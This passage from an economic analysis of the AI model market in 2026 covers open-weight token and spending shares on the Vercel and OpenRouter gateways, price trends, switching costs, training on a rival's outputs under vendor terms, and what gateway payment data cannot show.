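Open-weight models gained share quickly on both gateways in 2026. The Vercel figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two shares.

| Gateway and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of closed tokens relative to open-weight ones |
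|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | – | – |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | about 10 times or more |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | about 8 times |
| OpenRouter, first week of December 2025 | 31% | – | – |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73% to 78% | a little over a quarter | roughly 8 to 10 times |

The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July. It fell by another 23.2% in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). The total fall over the two months was 34%.

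Almost all of the fall came from customers moving to cheaper models. If open-weight and closed tokens had each kept their average June price, and only their shares of the traffic had changed, the overall average price would have dropped by about 33%. Makers of closed models lost share of volume but mostly held their prices, with the average closed token about 4% cheaper in August than in June. Newer models may have given customers more for the same money, which an average price doesn't capture.

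The makers of open-weight models don't necessarily receive the money customers spend on them. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, other companies can host it and sell access, subject to the licence. The number of providers that run models for OpenRouter's customers grew from 78 to 131 during the year, and several often compete to serve the same model. A maker such as DeepSeek or Alibaba earns directly from a request only if the customer picks the maker's own service or the licence requires the host to pay. Hosts sell nearly identical products, so competition keeps their margins down unless processors are scarce.

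These shares are weak evidence about the use of small or fine-tuned models. DeepSeek alone processed 22.6% of Vercel's tokens in June, more than three quarters of the open-weight share, and its main models are large general ones. Much of the shift was from one general model to another. Token counts also mostly reflect agents, which accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but only 21% of its requests. A classifier that handles a million short messages adds very little to these totals.

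Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* describes the leading teams as using lightweight models to extract and tag information and frontier models to combine it into an answer. It gives this as an example of good practice but doesn't report how many teams work that way. Datadog sells software that monitors AI systems, and a system with several models gives it more to monitor.

Vercel and OpenRouter also have an interest in what their figures show. Both sell access to many models through one account, so they benefit when customers believe that the best model changes often and that they shouldn't commit to one. This is more a reason to doubt what their reports emphasize than to doubt the totals, which come from billing records that outsiders can't check.

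### Gateways, applications and the cost of switching

Stripe, the payments company, acquired OpenRouter, a gateway between customers and models, in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026). OpenRouter doesn't need to guess which model will win. From early January to late November, paid token use on it grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold, so revenue from a percentage fee would have grown more than eightfold even as the average price per token fell by 84%. But gateways are also easy to imitate, and a customer who sends a very large volume to one vendor can contract with it directly.

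Companies that sell finished software received more of the spending on generative AI than the makers of models did. Menlo Ventures' *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* estimates that companies spent 37 billion dollars on generative AI in 2025, up from 11.5 billion in 2024, and that 19 billion of the 2025 total went to applications and other products for end users. The estimate combines a survey of about 500 US decision-makers with Menlo's model of the market. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

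That 19 billion is revenue, and application makers pay their model vendors out of it. A customer service product that charges 100 dollars and spends 40 on tokens has 60 left for everything else. Cheaper classification increases that remainder until a competitor using the same model offers the product for less.

How long a vendor keeps a customer depends on switching costs, and the evidence on this appears contradictory. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports, from Vercel data, that models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If usage halves every six weeks, a model keeps a quarter of its traffic after three months and about 0.25% after a year.

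*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes a much slower process. In October, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous 12 months, 47% of the companies had replaced the model in a working system while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model itself, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found the change almost effortless, about 6% of all respondents.

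The gateway data and VentureBeat's findings can both be true. The gateway's traffic comes disproportionately from agents and new projects, where a developer can pick the newest model in a menu, while VentureBeat asked about systems that customers or employees already depend on. If one developer spends three weeks changing such a system at 80 dollars an hour, the work costs 9,600 dollars. That is more than a company would pay Jev in 40 years for a million short messages a month.

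Replacing one decision model with another should take less work, because the request format is often the same and the answers need no rewording. But the bills are so small that even the remaining testing discourages customers from switching to a cheaper vendor. The early rush to Jev may therefore be worth more to TypeSafe than the revenue it brought in, if the teams that tried it in September built it into their products.

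### Training on a rival's answers

A competitor can also train its own model on Jev's answers. A million churn decisions from Jev cost about $19, while paying people to label a million short messages would cost about $400,000 at the earlier estimate. Jev also returns a probability for each option, which is more useful for training a smaller model than a label alone because it shows which cases are close. At least one open decision model was trained partly on Jev's answers.

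OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. However, OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 explicitly allowed customers to train classifiers on its models' outputs, as long as they didn't distribute or sell the classifiers. Under those terms, a telecom company could train a churn classifier on labels from OpenAI's models and run it in its own chatbot, but a software supplier could not sell such a classifier to telecom companies.

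A contract binds only the customer who signed it. If that customer publishes a million texts with the vendor's answers, a third party who downloads them has made no promise to the vendor. It is also hard for the vendor to detect a company that is collecting training labels, because its requests are similar to those of a company that really has a million messages to sort. The vendor can limit volumes or close an account, but by then it has already delivered the labels.

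### What the payment data miss

Vercel's customers are mostly developers who build web applications, and their spending differs from that of large companies. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports a survey of chief information officers at large companies. OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on the leading models, and 78% of them used OpenAI's models in live systems. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic alone took 65% of spending in July. The survey is older than the gateway data, and its respondents expected Anthropic and Google to gain, so some of the difference may be due to timing. a16z (Andreessen Horowitz) led TypeSafe's funding round.

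Decision models may therefore have a smaller share of requests among large companies than the 26% on Vercel's gateway, because large companies take longer to approve a new supplier. Their share could also be larger, because a bank that sorts millions of documents has more repetitive decisions to make than a start-up with a web application. Two months of data from one gateway aren't enough to show which is true.

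Spending doesn't show who makes a profit either. If TypeSafe sold below cost, its investors would be paying part of its customers' bills. If running Jev cost twice its price, TypeSafe would lose 126,000 dollars a day at three trillion tokens a day, or 46 million a year, and 870 million dollars would cover almost 19 years of such losses. TypeSafe says it is profitable, which suggests that it isn't selling below cost, but a stable price over two months isn't evidence either way.

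The largest gap in gateway data is bespoke classifiers that companies run on their own machines. Walmart's search model and Visa's model for rare payments process enormous volumes, none of which Vercel or OpenRouter can count. If a company making a billion decisions a month replaced Jev with its own classifier, the gateway would lose a billion requests a month but only about $19,000 in spending. The index would show a fall in classification, although the company was still sorting as many messages as before.

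The largest buyers have the most to gain from building their own classifiers. Meituan's search makes more than 100 million decisions a day. At Jev's price for a churn message, 100 million decisions would cost about 1,900 dollars, or roughly 700,000 dollars a year at that daily volume, which is enough to employ several developers. The theory predicts that such companies will build classifiers or use the threat of building them to negotiate, but gateway data can neither confirm nor refute this.

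The same goes for the prediction that owners of labelled data will do well, because their gains come as fewer mistakes and more sales. Walmart's live test, in which visitors added products to their carts more often, is the kind of evidence needed. Measuring Walmart's gain would require multiplying the extra purchases by the profit on each and subtracting the cost of the labels, developers and machines.
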